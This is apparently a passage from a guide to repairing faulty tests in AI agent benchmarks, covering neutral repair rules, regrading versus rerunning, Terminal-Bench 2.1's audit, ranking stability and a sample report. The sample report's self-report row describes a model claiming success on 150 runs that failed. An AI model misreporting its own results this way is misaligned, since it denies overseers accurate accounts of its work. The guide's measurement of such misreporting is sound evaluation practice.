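A report that excludes tasks should give the number of tasks before and after the exclusion, as Xiao and Cai (2026) recommend in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. They also found a scorer that silently left out questions a model hadn't answered. Counting GPT6 Luna's 24 missing answers as failures lowered its score from 52.3% to 47.9%.

### Keeping repairs neutral

The evaluator should write the repair rule before anyone calculates its effect on the scores. One possible rule is that a test may require only what the prompt or the existing code supports. The people applying it shouldn't know which model's submission prompted the complaint.

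The search for faults can favour a model too. Suppose an evaluator reads only model A's failures, finds ten unfair tests and repairs them for every model. Model A will probably still gain most, because the evaluator hasn't looked for tests that are unfair to model B. Reading equal numbers of failures from every model reduces this problem. Regrading only one model, as on the CORE-Bench leaderboard, makes it worse.

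After the repairs, the evaluator can check how much each rule helped each model. Hu and colleagues ran every saved solution with both a 2024 and a current set of numerical libraries, and accepted it if it passed with either. Compared with using only the older set, this added between 7 and 9 passes out of 287 subproblems for each of the four models they checked, and the subproblems were nearly the same across models. A rule that added forty passes for one model and three for another would need a closer look, although it could still be right.

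Each change needs a record of what it replaced and why. Hu and colleagues had a second expert try to refute every fix, and a script confirmed that the released files matched the record. Without such a record, even the maintainers' accounts can be hard to reconcile. The release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) describes the fault in query-optimize as tests written for one dialect of SQL when the instructions specified another. It doesn't mention the byte-for-byte requirement, but the maintainers also published a task-by-task discussion of the changes.

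### Regrading or running again

Evaluators can regrade a model's saved output if the repair changes nothing the model saw or used. In an example from Xiao and Cai, the scorer for a set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Fixing this and another fault, which rejected every answer of zero, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91 for each of three models, without rerunning any of them.

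If the prompt, the tools or the agent's resources change, every model has to run again. Terminal-Bench marks such changes with a new major version. It raises the second of its three version numbers when regrading is enough, and the third when old results remain valid.

Version 2.1 predates this scheme. *Benchmarks as Software* lists 28 repaired tasks in that version, 17 of which had new instructions, environments or limits, so under the current rule it would have been version 3.0. Of the other 11 tasks, six had changes only to the tests, or to the tests and the reference solution, and five had changes only to the reference solution.

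Other projects use simpler schemes. *Task Versioning*, the policy for Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, requires a new version number for any change that could make scores incomparable. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, never edits a published release. Its developers issue corrections as a new release and compare results only within the same release.

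Regrading can introduce new errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded saved runs from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. On four files, the newer software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still finished and printed a result.

As a simple precaution, the evaluator can first regrade with the old harness to check that it reproduces the recorded verdicts, then switch to the new version and list every verdict that changes. Old code can also fail because a correction changed what the tests require. Hu and colleagues' corrections changed the required function signatures or return values in 16 subproblems, so some earlier answers no longer fitted the tests.

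### The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit

*Benchmarks as Software*, also presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most detailed account of such a repair. Terminal-Bench 2.0's developers had carefully reviewed its 89 tasks before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects.

AI agents collected these reports, the task files and the logs of earlier runs, then proposed repairs. Another check rebuilt each task and ran its reference solution. The maintainers made the final decisions and repaired 28 tasks, or 31%. Z.ai's earlier audit had identified 11 of them.

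The human decisions changed which tasks made the final list. The published precision (57.1%) and recall (71.4%) imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were among the final 28. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their proposals helped to shape the final list.

The researchers then ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on both versions. The table shows the five largest gains and the largest fall, averaged over the agents.

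| Task | What changed | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests and limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

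The five gains make up about 63% of all the movement on the repaired tasks. According to the paper, agents had often produced valid solutions to these tasks, but the old tests rejected them. Only the tests changed in the two polyglot tasks, so regrading saved work could have revealed those gains without new runs.

Pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Some of the smaller falls may be due to chance. The fall on overfull-hbox happened because a broken build had left the old grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. This shows that a change listed as affecting only the reference solution can still affect scores.

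The changes amount to about 4 points when averaged over all 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and moved up three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks.

### Scores and rankings

The order of the agents hardly changed. The paper measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

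ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents. The result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, 0.958 means that the squared changes add up to about 48, which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places.

This suggests that faulty tests undermine claims such as "this agent solves 60% of the tasks" more than claims that one agent is better than another. Most of the faults affected every agent, so they lowered all the scores. The ranking is less reliable for agents with similar scores. When the researchers allowed much more time, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4.

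One benchmark isn't enough to answer the question, because results differ between benchmarks. On SciCode, the corrections raised twelve models' accuracy on subproblems from 45–60% to 84–98%. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between the original and corrected versions is only about 0.31, and Kimi K3 fell from first place to tenth.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared how 16 systems that write database queries ranked on the original and corrected versions of the same tasks. Some moved as many as nine places. But on SWE-bench Verified, as described earlier, removing the mismatched tasks moved most systems only a place or two.

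The initial gaps between the models probably explain part of this. The SciCode models started within 15 points of one another, and most of the scores come from single runs, so small changes could easily reorder them. The Terminal-Bench agents included much weaker models, which stay near the bottom however the tests change. A high rank correlation across a wide range of models is therefore of little use to someone choosing between the top two.

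### Comparing old and new scores

A higher score after a repair may reflect a better model or a fairer benchmark. The easiest way to tell which is to run an old model on both versions of the benchmark.

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected a benchmark of office tasks and re-scored models on it. GPT-4 had the best published score in 2024, at 43%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 98% on the corrected version in 2026. In a new run, GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. So of the 55-point rise, 8 points came from the corrections and about 41 from the better model. The other 6 points came from GPT-4 scoring higher on the old version than it had in 2024, perhaps because the newer set-up handles tool calls differently.

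Grading the same outputs under both versions shows how much the tests alone contributed. Hu and colleagues did this for SciCode and also collected new answers to the corrected prompts. The table shows how many of the 287 subproblems each model passed.

| Model | Old answers, old tests | Old answers, corrected tests | New answers, corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
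| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

Regrading accounts for 20% to 35% of each model's gain. The rest comes from clearer prompts and chance differences between the two sets of answers, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. Regrading alone would have badly understated the effect of the repairs, because many original prompts left out a convention the answer depended on.

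Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to compare models properly after an evaluation is updated. The evaluator can run the older models on the new version, but this is impossible if a company has withdrawn them. The evaluator can also test the new model on the old version, which is often cheaper but keeps the old faults.

If neither option works, the evaluator can compare scores on just the unchanged tasks, such as the 61 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The limits and scaffold still have to match, and the result applies only to those tasks.

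### A sample report

A published result should show what the harness recorded, what the reviewers found, how the repairs changed the score and what share of runs was graded. Liu found that a 13-point gap between two agents on an airline benchmark closed once all of the trailing agent's conversations were graded. Only about half of them had reached the grader before, and the rest had counted as failures.

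The report below uses the 500-run example, with further invented details. In it, the evaluator repaired some tests after the review and regraded the same outputs. The corrected pass rate doesn't change, because the reviewers judged the code, which is the same. If the reviewed runs helped the evaluator find the faulty tests, the evaluator needs a fresh sample to check the repaired harness, or the harness will look more accurate than it is.

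| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 repository tasks, five attempts each, none excluded |
| Agent scaffold | Name, version, prompt and settings published; no internet access |
| Time limits | 60 minutes for the agent, 10 minutes for the tests |
| Memory | 8 GB reserved, process killed at 24 GB |
| Raw harness pass rate, version 1.0 | 300/500 (60.0%) |
| Same outputs, repaired version 1.1 | 313/500 (62.6%); 22 failures became passes and 9 passes became failures |
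| Runs graded | 500/500, after reruns |
| Infrastructure errors | 18 first attempts (3.6%), all rerun, of which 11 passed; counting all 18 as failures gives 57.8% under version 1.0 |
| Agent timeouts | 12 (2.4%), counted as failures |
| Harness passes reviewed | 60 of 300, chosen at random; 54 correct |
| Harness failures reviewed | 60 of 200, chosen at random; 12 correct |
| Corrected pass rate | 62%; 95% interval 57% to 67% for these runs, about 53% to 71% for similar tasks |
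| Reviewer agreement on passes | Both accept 52, only the first 2, only the second 2, both reject 4; kappa 0.63 |
| Reviewer agreement on failures | Both accept 10, only the first 3, only the second 3, both reject 44; kappa 0.71 |
| Self-report agreement | 341/500 (68.2%) under version 1.0; the model claimed success on 291 passes and 150 failures, and admitted failure on 9 passes and 50 failures |
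| Repair rules | Written before scoring; tests may require only what the prompt or existing code supports; submitted code left unchanged |
| Changes in version 1.1 | Tests only, with prompts and limits unchanged; every change and altered verdict published |
| Other models | All regraded under version 1.1, with passes and failures reviewed separately for each |
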